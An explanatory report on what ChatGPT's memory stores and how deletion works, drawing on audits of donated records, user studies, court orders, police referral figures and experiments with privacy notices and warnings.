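OpenAI says a good memory should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay up to date. A system could do all three well and still keep facts the user never expected it to keep. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again", which a user would presumably say only after ChatGPT had brought Stan up.

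### The memory summary and what deletion removes

Users of the current system can open a memory summary, a short overview of things like their work, hobbies and travel. They can correct it, add to it or ask ChatGPT not to raise a subject. OpenAI says on its help page, as of October 2026, that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources it does not display individually. The page does not define "unsuitable". ChatGPT may therefore remember a subject that is missing from the summary, as it did in tests by Jarin and colleagues.

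Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. A list called Sources may appear below an answer, showing which past chat, file or email contributed to it. The list could reassure a user who suspects that their phone overheard a conversation, but it may not include everything that shaped the answer.

Deleting something is more complicated than it looks, because the same fact can be in several places.

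| What the user does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the user's history | Any saved note that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved note | ChatGPT stops using the note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The chat in which the user mentioned the fact |
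| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved notes |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | The chats |

Someone who regrets telling ChatGPT about a miscarriage would have to delete the saved note and every chat, file and connected email that mentions it. If they only switch memory off and later switch it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Even while memory is off, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

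An easier option is to use a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories. Before starting one, the user can choose whether it may draw on existing memories. But temporary chats only help people who know before asking a question that they won't want it kept in ChatGPT's memory.

### What donated records contain

The best evidence on what ChatGPT saves comes from people who asked OpenAI for a copy of their data, a right under European data protection law, and gave it to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* covers 80 such donors, mostly from the United States and Europe. Of these, 65 had at least one saved note, for a total of 2,050 notes. The data predate the June 2026 system and cover only the saved notes, not what ChatGPT derived from past chats in the background.

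The paper's best-known figure is that ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the notes without the user asking. To measure this, the researchers searched the message before each note for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases. This method would miss a request worded differently, such as "from now on, assume I'm vegetarian". Notes created without a request were not necessarily secret, since the app could display a notice when it saved something. However, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that the notice did not always appear when its researchers tried the feature.

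According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 28 per cent of the notes contained personal data such as names or details of someone's job. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the legal definitions. When they checked 100 notes by hand, they agreed with the model only 74 per cent of the time on average, so the figure is approximate. About 7 per cent of notes contained data that the law specially protects, most often about health, but 35 per cent of participants had at least one note about their health.

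The researchers also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the notes, counting any note that recorded what a person wanted, intended, felt, believed or knew. Most of this information was less intrusive than it sounds. Nearly three quarters of these notes recorded a desire, which includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14 per cent of them, or about 7 per cent of all notes, recorded an emotion. Some of those were intimate, such as a note that the user had "been feeling lonely at times".

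GPT-4o classified 77 per cent of the notes as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, and another 14 per cent as following logically from it. The remaining 9 per cent had weak support or none, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. People who read their notes will mostly recognise their own words. If the notes alarm them, it is probably because ChatGPT kept what they said rather than because it guessed something they had never told it.

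Zaman and Hoque studied health information in chats that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. They had an open model, Llama 3.3, label 179,057 conversations, and it found personal health information in 21 per cent. Much of this was mild. The most common kind was a person's age, gender or job, given as background to a question, while 16 per cent of the health-related chats described symptoms. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so the count probably includes some questions about other people.

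The same audit labelled 41 per cent of 7,051 memory entries as health disclosures, which is almost certainly too high. The model gave 82 per cent of all entries the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health data or only general content. On the study's own scale, at most 18 per cent of entries revealed anything about a person's health. The 41 per cent figure seems to include many notes that recorded only someone's age or occupation.

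ChatGPT's memory can record a passing symptom as a permanent trait. In one example from Zaman and Hoque, with details changed to protect the donor, it noted that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may have gone within a week, but the note would have remained until somebody changed it. The June 2026 system is meant to fix outdated notes like this, although OpenAI demonstrates it with travel plans rather than illnesses. Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, but their counts suggest otherwise. Symptoms made up 16 per cent of the health disclosures in chats but only 4 per cent of those in memory. The share concerning mental illness, sexual health and other stigmatised conditions also fell, from 8 to 5 per cent.

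In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella gives a less alarming picture of what appear to be the same donated records. He counted more notes, 12,112 from 766 users, probably because Zaman and Hoque had combined the notes from each conversation. About 65 per cent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Only 84 notes were highly sensitive, on subjects such as addiction, immigration status or a mental health crisis, but they belonged to 46 people, or 6 per cent of the users. More than a quarter of users had notes that identified somebody else, such as a child or a former partner, who would have no way of knowing they exist.

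Garimella's analysis was informal. He did it in a few hours, relied on GPT-5 for the labels, and warns that the results may contain errors. He found that users had asked for only 0.6 per cent of the notes, whereas Zaman and Hoque put the figure at 4.6 per cent. The share depends on what counts as a request, but all three analyses found that ChatGPT wrote nearly all the notes without being asked.

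These audits will be harder to repeat on the current system. Zaman and Hoque observe that the data users can download from OpenAI no longer seems to include memory entries. Researchers can still chat with ChatGPT as invented users and test what it remembers, as Jarin and colleagues did, but that cannot show what it has stored about real people.

### What users think the memory does

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Participants had very different ideas of how it works. Some thought it lasted only as long as one chat. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and worried that their information might reach other users. A few correctly described a system that summarises what people type and stores the summaries separately.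 Many admitted they did not know, including one participant who worked in AI research.

These beliefs give people different reasons to hold back. Someone who thinks ChatGPT forgets everything when a chat ends has no reason to be careful about memory, even though ChatGPT may be recording what they say. That belief was correct until April 2024, so it may simply be out of date. Someone who thinks their words go into training has confused memory with training, but is partly right, because OpenAI may also use personal chats to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

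Participants kept information such as bank card numbers, unpublished research, home addresses and political views out of their chats. A person loses nothing by leaving out a card number. Avoiding politics could be a chilling effect if the person would otherwise have wanted to discuss it. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that a feeling of constant monitoring leads to self-censorship, but they don't report it as a finding. Participants mostly described leaving details out of their questions rather than not asking them.

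One participant, who had studied software engineering, could delete a memory in the app but doubted that the company would delete it from its database. This doubt was reasonable, because OpenAI may keep logs, and Jarin and colleagues could still get details out of ChatGPT after deletion.

The opposite mistake, trusting deletion too much, seems to be more common. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues) surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least monthly. Almost all expected the company to permanently erase their chat history within a few days of their deleting it. Nearly half expected the model to lose whatever it had learned from their chats just as quickly, though no company can yet make a model do this reliably at scale. Such misplaced trust would lead people to say more to a chatbot.

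People can also change their minds about ChatGPT's memory once they see what it has stored. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. They believed its memory was more detailed and accurate than a person's, and that it could not forget. That last belief fits the stored chat logs better than the memory feature, which does not keep every detail. Participants also thought that memory could help build a relationship, so they did not see it only as a threat.

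The users' surprise suggests that they had not thought of ChatGPT as keeping such a record, in which case fear of the record cannot have stopped them from asking anything before they learned of it. Learning about it upset them, which supports the view that perceived surveillance causes distress. But their distress does not show that they asked fewer questions afterwards, since they might have deleted a few notes and carried on.

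### Sensitive chats and the people who still have them

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents also tended to disagree that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35 per cent their finances and 27 per cent their mental health.

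The survey rules out that nearly everyone who considers chats sensitive avoids talking about health. Of all respondents, 82 per cent considered chats sensitive and 47 per cent talked about health, so at least 29 per cent must have done both (82 + 47 − 100). That is more than a third of the people who considered chats sensitive.

People can consider information sensitive without being afraid to share it. They consider their medical records sensitive and still go to the doctor, because they want the doctor, but not other people, to know about their health. A ChatGPT user may likewise see no conflict between rating health information as sensitive and asking about a rash.

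The survey cannot show how many people held back. If 47 in every 100 users had a health question and all of them asked it, the survey would find that 47 per cent had discussed health. It would find the same if 60 had a question and 13 decided not to ask. To tell these situations apart, researchers would need to ask people what they had wanted to discuss but didn't. Even people who had discussed health may have held back, since someone who asked about a sore knee but not about a sexually transmitted infection would still count among the 47 per cent.

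Tran and colleagues also recruited only people who used ChatGPT at least monthly, so their sample excluded anyone who had stopped using it because of its memory or had never started. The man in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues who would not discuss his sexual orientation with a chatbot illustrates both problems. If he avoided ChatGPT altogether, Tran and colleagues would not have recruited him. If he used it only for recipes, he would have been counted among the 94 per cent of respondents who had not discussed sexual or erotic subjects, together with people who had no such question to ask.

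The donated records probably leave out even more of the people who hold back, because donors who were willing to give researchers their entire chat history are likely to worry less about being recorded than other users. The 21 per cent of chats that contained health information may therefore overstate how freely most people talk.

Malki and colleagues come closer to measuring restraint among people who still use chatbots. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, so they were less likely to attract people with strong views about it. About 27 per cent of respondents had removed sensitive details from a prompt. Even if it were relevant to their task, 21 per cent said they were not at all willing to share their medical history, and 33 per cent said they would not share details of their personal lives and relationships.

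These answers suggest that a sizeable minority holds something back, though not necessarily because of memory. How much they lose depends on what they leave out. Removing their name from a question about blood pressure doesn't change the advice, but leaving out a medicine they are taking might make it dangerous. Respondents said they found this difficult because they could not always tell which details the chatbot needed.

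The donated data may already contain part of the answer, because the donors' histories run from their first chat to February 2026 and cover the months before and after ChatGPT began to use past chats. Researchers could check whether each person asked about health or relationships less often afterwards, and whether the drop came earlier for paying subscribers, who got the feature first. Unlike the counts of Wikipedia views after June 2013, this would follow individuals. It would still miss people who had left ChatGPT or refused to donate, and it would work only if enough donors had noticed the new feature.

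Users' comfort with memory also depends on which records it uses. Respondents in Tran and colleagues' survey were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers, averaging 63 on a scale from 0 to 100. For email, the average was only 17. ChatGPT's memory can now use connected email, so people who accept a memory of past chats may not accept the current feature.

The survey also tested whether people care who receives their data. Each respondent rated 30 invented cases in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. Ratings barely differed whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency. Respondents did find sharing less appropriate when they hadn't been told about the data collection than when they had been asked for consent first, but only by about 4 points out of 100. The small difference between recipients fits poorly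 with the Google results, in which people seemed to avoid different subjects depending on who they thought might be watching. But the cases varied seven details at once, and respondents may not have paid much attention to any one of them. They were also judging whether sharing was acceptable rather than deciding what to ask ChatGPT.

The privacy paradox is the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour. One explanation is that people weigh the risk and decide the benefit is worth it. For example, some participants in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues valued ChatGPT's company more than they worried about the record of their conversations. People who make this choice may still feel uneasy.

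Another explanation is resignation. Malki and colleagues found that some people were cynical about privacy or overwhelmed by the technology. Only 7 per cent had opted out of having their chats used for training, and most of those who knew they could opt out had not. Resigned users might ask every question they have and still depend on a company they do not trust. If the harm is dependence, their heavy use of ChatGPT would not show that they were unharmed.

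Many people may not know what ChatGPT keeps. In the British survey, 91 per cent thought that a company's staff could read a user's chats, but only 40 per cent had heard of this happening before the researchers raised it. Most of the people interviewed for *AI Never Forgets* also seem to have been unaware of what ChatGPT remembered. The questions they asked before they found out are a poor guide to what they will ask once ChatGPT starts to bring up things they had forgotten telling it.

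## Chats that family, courts or police might read

Most people in the British survey thought a chatbot company's staff could read their chats. A sister who shares the account, a lawyer in a divorce case or a police officer might also read them, and each could use what they found differently. Two interview studies from 2026 suggest that what people hold back, and how, depends on who they think might read their chats.

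### Accounts that several people share

Some people split the cost of a ChatGPT subscription, although OpenAI's terms forbid it. They can usually open each other's chats. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a chatbot account, most often with family, and interviewed 36 people about the experience.

The most common rule among sharers was to respect one another's privacy, yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking at other people's chats. Looking often leaves no trace. One mother read what her child had typed after a scolding and wished she had not. In another group, colleagues joked about a fortune-telling request they had come across.

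Interviewees knew that others might read their chats, and they changed what they typed. One wanted ChatGPT to tell their fortune from their date of birth, but said "I think about asking, then stop myself." Another switched to more formal, polite wording. Some deleted chats afterwards or opened a free account of their own for private questions.

These losses seem mostly small, since a person who moves a question to another account still gets an answer. The interviews also cannot show how much of the caution came from sharing an account. One interviewee who kept personal worries off a shared account said they would probably have done the same on a private one. Comparing people's chats before and after they began sharing would give a better estimate.

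Other interviewees wrote for their audience. One asked ChatGPT for English practice and adjusted the wording to make their English look better to whoever read it. Another hoped that people would see their chats and some of it would "rub off in a good way". This fits Penney's view that people who feel watched conform to what others find acceptable. Account sharers have a real audience, unlike someone reading an encyclopedia alone.

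Some people preferred to share accounts with strangers. One interviewee felt self-conscious when a friend suggested that four of them share an account, and thought sharing with strangers would be more comfortable. Strangers could have read just as much, so the interviewee was evidently worried about who would read the chats rather than how likely they were to be read.

### Asking about abortion and miscarriage

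*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* draws on interviews with 18 Americans (14 women and four non-binary people) who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. The US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

Six participants recognised that the government could subpoena chats from the company. Nine worried more broadly about government surveillance, for example that certain words typed in Texas might trigger a report. One woman feared that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later had a miscarriage, someone might conclude from the old chat that she had ended the pregnancy.

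Even so, 11 of the 18 had given a chatbot personal details. One woman, in a state where abortion is legal, described her symptoms during an abortion at home and asked how much bleeding should worry her. Another participant gave their location while looking for a clinic for a friend, in a state with a ban.

Most participants were comfortable asking chatbots about reproductive health in general, but 12 were more cautious about abortion. In states with abortion bans, six said they would not ask a chatbot about it, while two said they would or already had. Elsewhere, four said they would not ask and five said they would. Fear of prosecution could explain this difference, but in so small a group it could easily be due to chance. Some people also avoided chatbots because they trusted other sources more.

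Fifteen participants had withheld something, such as their name, age or medical details. One asked only general questions and accepted that she would get general answers. A 29-year-old woman in Tennessee had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage, but didn't because she "didn't want to share that".

She is a documented example of someone who decided not to ask a chatbot a lawful question. She had rated her concern about privacy at 2 out of 10, so she would have counted as unworried in a survey of attitudes. Tennessee bans abortion, but she did not say whether she was thinking of the police, the company or someone else. The study probably understates how often people hold back such questions, because it recruited only people who already used chatbots for them.

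Several participants discussed menopause freely but said they would be more careful about abortion. Americans' Google searches changed similarly after the Snowden disclosures, when people cut back on searches that might interest the government but not on embarrassing ones.

### Reviewers and advertising systems

Some of what these people feared can happen. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserve the right to have people read chats. Only Gemini warned users in the chat interface not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A company may keep a reviewed chat for up to three years after the user deletes it.

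These documents show what a company may do, but they don't give the number of chats its staff read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software scans for possible violations and passes flagged accounts or conversations to trained reviewers. A question about perimenopause is therefore much less likely than a threat to reach a person, although users cannot check whether anyone has read a particular chat.

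Automated advertising systems can also process chats. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. Christakis found that personalised advertising was on by default and that the system used past chats and stored memories to choose advertisements if memory was also on.

Twelve participants in the reproductive health study feared that companies would sell their data. That fear seems largely mistaken for these five services, which all promise in some form not to sell it. But one participant worried more specifically about seeing an advertisement for a sexually transmitted disease test after asking about pain. A company can choose such an advertisement itself without selling the chat to anyone.

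### Courts

The best-known court order about chatbot records came in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not the Enterprise and Edu plans.

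OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep data it had already set aside, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the law firm Duane Morris. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was storing some user data from April to September of that year, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein also upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, rejecting its argument that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March the court ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

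In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chats and concealed its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright dispute without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

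This case probably poses little danger to any one user. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the chats, and the newspapers' lawyers are looking for copied journalism, not details about users' health. But the events a user describes in a chat can still identify them. The case also supports the account of harm as dependence, because OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days and a court overrode that promise in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with the users.

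The risk is more direct when users face legal trouble themselves. Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, describes a 2026 case in which a criminal defendant had used a chatbot to prepare reports on his defence strategy. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that about 31 documents recording these exchanges were not covered by privilege, which would have kept them from the prosecution. In the second part of his study, Christakis (2026) points out that an opponent can also demand someone's chats in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. A husband might read what his wife asked ChatGPT about leaving him, even if he never had her password.

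OpenAI (2026) promises to tell users before disclosing their data in a civil case, where legally possible and appropriate. The notice gives users a chance to object, but it comes long after they decided what to type.

### Police requests and police referrals

Police can obtain chats by asking the company for them. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Requests have grown quickly, according to OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and its page *Trust & transparency*.

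| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For other user data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months, but they remain rare for a service of ChatGPT's size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to such requests. The figures are not broken down by suspected crime, so they don't show whether police are using the requests to investigate abortions, as some people fear.

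A narrow count of requests could also be falsely reassuring if one request covered many people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns about warrants that require a search company to identify everyone who typed a given phrase. Christakis expects similar warrants for chatbot prompts. EFF argues that the US Constitution already requires a specific warrant for chats and that people would hold back without such protection. Its legal argument is substantial, but it offers no evidence that people would hold back.

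A warrant rule would not cover chats that the company reports on its own initiative. OpenAI changed its reporting rules after a mass shooting. Mother Jones (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI staff debated whether to tell police about a user in British Columbia, but company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. According to The Logic, OpenAI later said it would have reported the messages under its new rules.

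The practice OpenAI published in April 2026 still refers to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but its criteria are now flexible enough to cover a user who never states the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers escalate the most serious cases for a fuller investigation before the company contacts the police.

Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site citing *USA Today*, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Federal agents passed two months of his messages, but not ChatGPT's replies, to the local sheriff's office. Police checked that the woman was safe and arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August.

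OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, though it plans regular reports from early 2027. A novelist writing a murder scene cannot judge how likely a police visit is without knowing how many referrals were mistaken.

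People who want to talk about suicide may have less reason to fear a police referral. In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The April 2026 statement mentions police only in cases of harm to others.

Other companies' thresholds for reporting to police may be harder to find. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two reports that Anthropic made to police within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. Anthropic does publish reports on government requests, and says it notifies affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency.

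### How the imagined reader changes what people type

People seem to guard their chats more against some unlikely readers than against more likely ones. Police read very few chats, but some people ruled out abortion as a subject because police might read theirs. A prosecution would be so serious that even a small chance of one could justify avoiding the subject.

A relative or colleague is far more likely than a court or the police to read someone's chats, and usually has less power to punish them. The Korean account sharers responded by softening their wording, deleting chats or asking their questions elsewhere. They avoided anything, even a personality test, that might look silly or reveal too much to someone they would see again.

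Of these possible readers, the company seems to deter people least. Almost all participants in the reproductive health study believed that the company received their conversations, and most were comfortable with the chatbot drawing conclusions about their health or sexual activity. They often left out their names or other details, but kept asking questions. A company may feel like the strangers whom some account sharers preferred, because it knows a lot about the user but will not bring it up in person.

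This comparison is tentative because the two studies involved different countries and subjects, and neither randomly varied who might read the chats. The survey by Tran and colleagues found little difference between recipients, but it asked about sharing chats rather than writing them.

The company also differs from the other readers because it can give them access to chats. Police and opposing lawyers can get chats from the company because it stores them, so a user who trusts OpenAI's staff completely may still have good reason to withhold something from ChatGPT.

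### Changing who can read the chats

A company can try to correct a mistaken fear, such as the belief that phones listen for advertisers. But it would be lying if it told people who share an account that nobody looks at their chats, and it could not honestly promise the woman in Tennessee that no court would ever see her question.

Christakis argues that unclear rules lead some users to censor themselves and others to say too much. Clearer rules would help people whose fears are unfounded, but they could make a well-informed person more cautious. If someone avoids a subject because police really can demand the chat, making it safe to ask requires changing what police can get.

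A fairly simple remedy for shared accounts would be for the provider to give each person on a subscription a separate, locked history, so that they could not read one another's chats. The provider would still hold every history, so a court could still order it to hand them over.

To protect chats from courts and police, a company has to hold less data that it can read. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, which would exclude advertising and training, keep chats only briefly and set technical barriers to staff access. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware the company cannot see into, so Meta cannot read them or easily hand them over.

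The same barrier would stop a company from noticing a threat. If the man in Florida had used such a mode, OpenAI could not have reported him, and police might not have checked on his former girlfriend in time. Limiting the sealed mode to health questions would reduce this problem, but a person planning violence could use it too. Companies would have to either accept missing some dangerous conversations or keep enough access to find them and leave other users with a reason to hold back.

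## Telling users what an assistant remembers

Telling users what an assistant records and infers about them is a less drastic remedy than locking the company out of their chats. Such a notice doesn't change the record, but it lets people make an informed choice about what to type. It also reminds them that the record exists. In the Swiss experiment, news stories about data collection made people less comfortable searching and giving their opinions, so a truthful notice might discourage people from asking questions they need answered.

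### The arguments for and against notice

The main argument for notifying users is that they cannot use a choice they don't know they have. For instance, a temporary chat is useful only to someone who knows before typing that ChatGPT would otherwise remember.

Disclosure can also correct false beliefs. People who wrongly think employees read every chat can feel freer to ask questions once they learn otherwise. Others would become more careful, including those who overestimate what deletion removes.

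If people say less after reading a notice about what an assistant remembers, it is hard to judge whether the notice has done harm. Some may be responding sensibly to a risk they had overlooked, while others may be giving up answers they need because of a real but remote danger. Researchers cannot tell these reactions apart by counting what people type. They would also have to ask what people believed before and after reading the notice, and whether they found the answer somewhere else.

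Privacy policies usually describe what a company may do but not how often it does it, which makes it hard for users to react in proportion to the risk. A user who reads only that OpenAI may disclose chats to governments cannot tell how rarely it does so, and may imagine that this happens all the time.

### A chatbot that promises to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested how people respond when a chatbot says whether it will remember them. In the study, 127 people in the United States had two short typed conversations with a chatbot, about a day apart. For 63 of them, the opening message described the chatbot as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they shared. For the other 64, it described the chatbot as a friendly companion that would remember, and the second conversation appeared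 below a transcript of the first.

Each participant had two conversations in random order, one about hobbies and tastes and one about loneliness. The loneliness conversation included a question about losses or broken relationships that still caused them pain. Both versions used the same questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote only the short replies acknowledging each answer. A typical conversation lasted about three minutes.

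| Conversation about loneliness | Stranger | Companion | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (1 to 7), everyone | 5.98 | 5.53 | Yes |
| Comfort, if this conversation came first | 5.92 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Comfort, if it came after hobbies | 6.04 | 5.87 | No |
| Self-rated honesty (1 to 7) | 6.61 | 6.39 | No |
| Words typed | 86 | 73 | No |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7), if it came after hobbies | 4.77 | 5.70 | Yes |

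People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger chatbot than with the companion, mainly when that conversation came first. Those who had already chatted about hobbies felt about equally comfortable with either, and enjoyed the companion more. Cox and colleagues suggest that the easy questions about hobbies helped people build rapport with the companion, and some participants said the same. But the statistical evidence that order matters is weak. Each combination of chatbot and order had only about 30 people, so the difference between the two comfort gaps (0.72 points when loneliness came first, 0.17 when hobbies did) could be due to chance.

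It is also unclear whether greater comfort led people to say more. Participants rated their own honesty close to the top of the scale in both versions, which left little room for a difference. They typed an average of 13 more words to the stranger, with a confidence interval from about 3 fewer words to 30 more. The researchers chose not to read the answers, so they could not tell whether longer answers revealed more.

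Some participants did describe holding back. One person who talked to the companion kept answers about personal relationships vague, and another left out names. A participant in the stranger group wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info".

The two chatbots differed in more than their memory. The stranger's message promised freedom from judgement, while the companion's promised closeness, and a chatbot that claims friendship may put people off regardless of what it stores. Every version also mentioned memory, so the promise to forget may have relaxed people, or the announcement of a memory may have unsettled them. Only the second effect would be a harm caused by telling users about memory.

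Raising the subject of memory at the start of a conversation, even to promise that nothing will be saved, can suggest to users that they are about to say something worth hiding. One participant who read that the chatbot would not save the conversation expected questions about secrets, and then found the questions about hobbies very broad.

The promise was not quite true either, because Cox and colleagues logged what people typed in both versions, for debugging and to count words. One participant felt able to be honest because they falsely believed their thoughts "were not collected and saved". A company that used the same method would be deceiving people about a record that a court could order it to hand over.

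### Cookie notices and privacy lessons

A privacy notice can discourage people from expressing political views. In an experiment with 540 people in the United States, published in 2023, the communication researcher Stoycheff varied what a website's privacy policy disclosed. One version disclosed the use of cookies, small files that can track people from site to site, and another disclosed content moderation. Both disclosures produced negative feelings, but only the cookie disclosure had a chilling effect on political expression.

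Stoycheff's article in The Conversation reports that the cookie message made people angry and afraid, and reduced their stated desire to express opinions, search for information and go against the status quo. Stoycheff calls this a "boomerang effect" of privacy laws meant to protect the public, and partly blames the frustration that websites build into such pop-ups, known as friction. People also disliked the disclosure about content moderation, but it did not silence them, which suggests that frustration alone does not explain the effect.

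Fear doesn't fully explain the result either. When the policy included a national security justification for the cookies or the moderation, people felt somewhat less afraid, but the chilling effect did not shrink. The drop in fear may have been too small to matter. If it wasn't, reassuring people about a record could make them feel better without making them speak more freely.

In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) used browser histories to test whether knowing more about online privacy makes people hold back or protect themselves. The participants were 500 students in Austria, mostly women. According to a summary by Festic and colleagues, none of the attempts to increase the students' knowledge had a significant effect on their behaviour.

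Both results could be correct. Stoycheff asked people what they were willing to do, which often differs from what they actually do. A cookie notice also appears just as someone is about to use a website, but they may have forgotten a privacy lesson by the time they next open a browser.

The Austrian study could easily have missed a small effect. If it had compared two groups of 250 students, about 60 per cent of whom normally searched for something sensitive, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been nearly 9 percentage points. That is far more than the 3.4-point drop in comfort with searching calculated from the Swiss results.

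Some notices may reassure people. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2024) describes earlier research on My Activity, the page where Google shows people what it has recorded about them. After looking at the page, people were less concerned about data collection and saw more benefit in it. The paper attributes this to such pages showing what a company collects but not how the company uses it.

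If so, their reassurance came partly from incomplete information. ChatGPT's memory summary could also reassure users without fully informing them, because someone who finds only a few harmless lines about work and travel may not realise that OpenAI leaves some details out.

*Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) reports experiments in which people's willingness to reveal private information depended on cues that had little to do with the real danger. In one experiment, people admitted to more questionable behaviour on an amateurish website than on a professional-looking one, although they had less reason to trust the amateurish site.

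A formal privacy statement could make people wary of a careful company, while a chatty assistant that never mentions its records could put them at ease. But these cues had less effect when researchers first got people to think about privacy. Telling users what an assistant remembers may also make them less influenced by such cues, but researchers who only count withheld answers would mistake this benefit for a harm.

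### Warnings before a message is sent

Some researchers have designed notices about individual messages rather than the whole service. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a warning panel. When the user presses send, the panel flags names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and social security numbers before the message leaves the browser. The user can delete an item, replace it with a false one or, for addresses and birth dates, make it vaguer. The panel also has shortcuts for switching off memory and keeping chats out of training.

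Ten computer science students did tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract, first without the panel and then with it a few days later. They did not know the study was about privacy. Without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information, and nobody anonymised anything or used the privacy settings. In the second session, nine tried to send details that the panel flagged. Three anonymised everything flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged.

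The students changed what they sent and still completed their tasks, which is about the best result a warning could have. But the details came from documents that the researchers had supplied, so no student had a private question that the warning might have stopped them from asking. The panel also always came second, so practice might have made the students more careful, though it is unlikely to explain such a large change.

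The panel gave some students a false sense of safety. Four noticed or suspected that it had missed sensitive details in their messages, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them. Another stopped anonymising after switching off memory and opting out of training, because they trusted the company to honour those choices.

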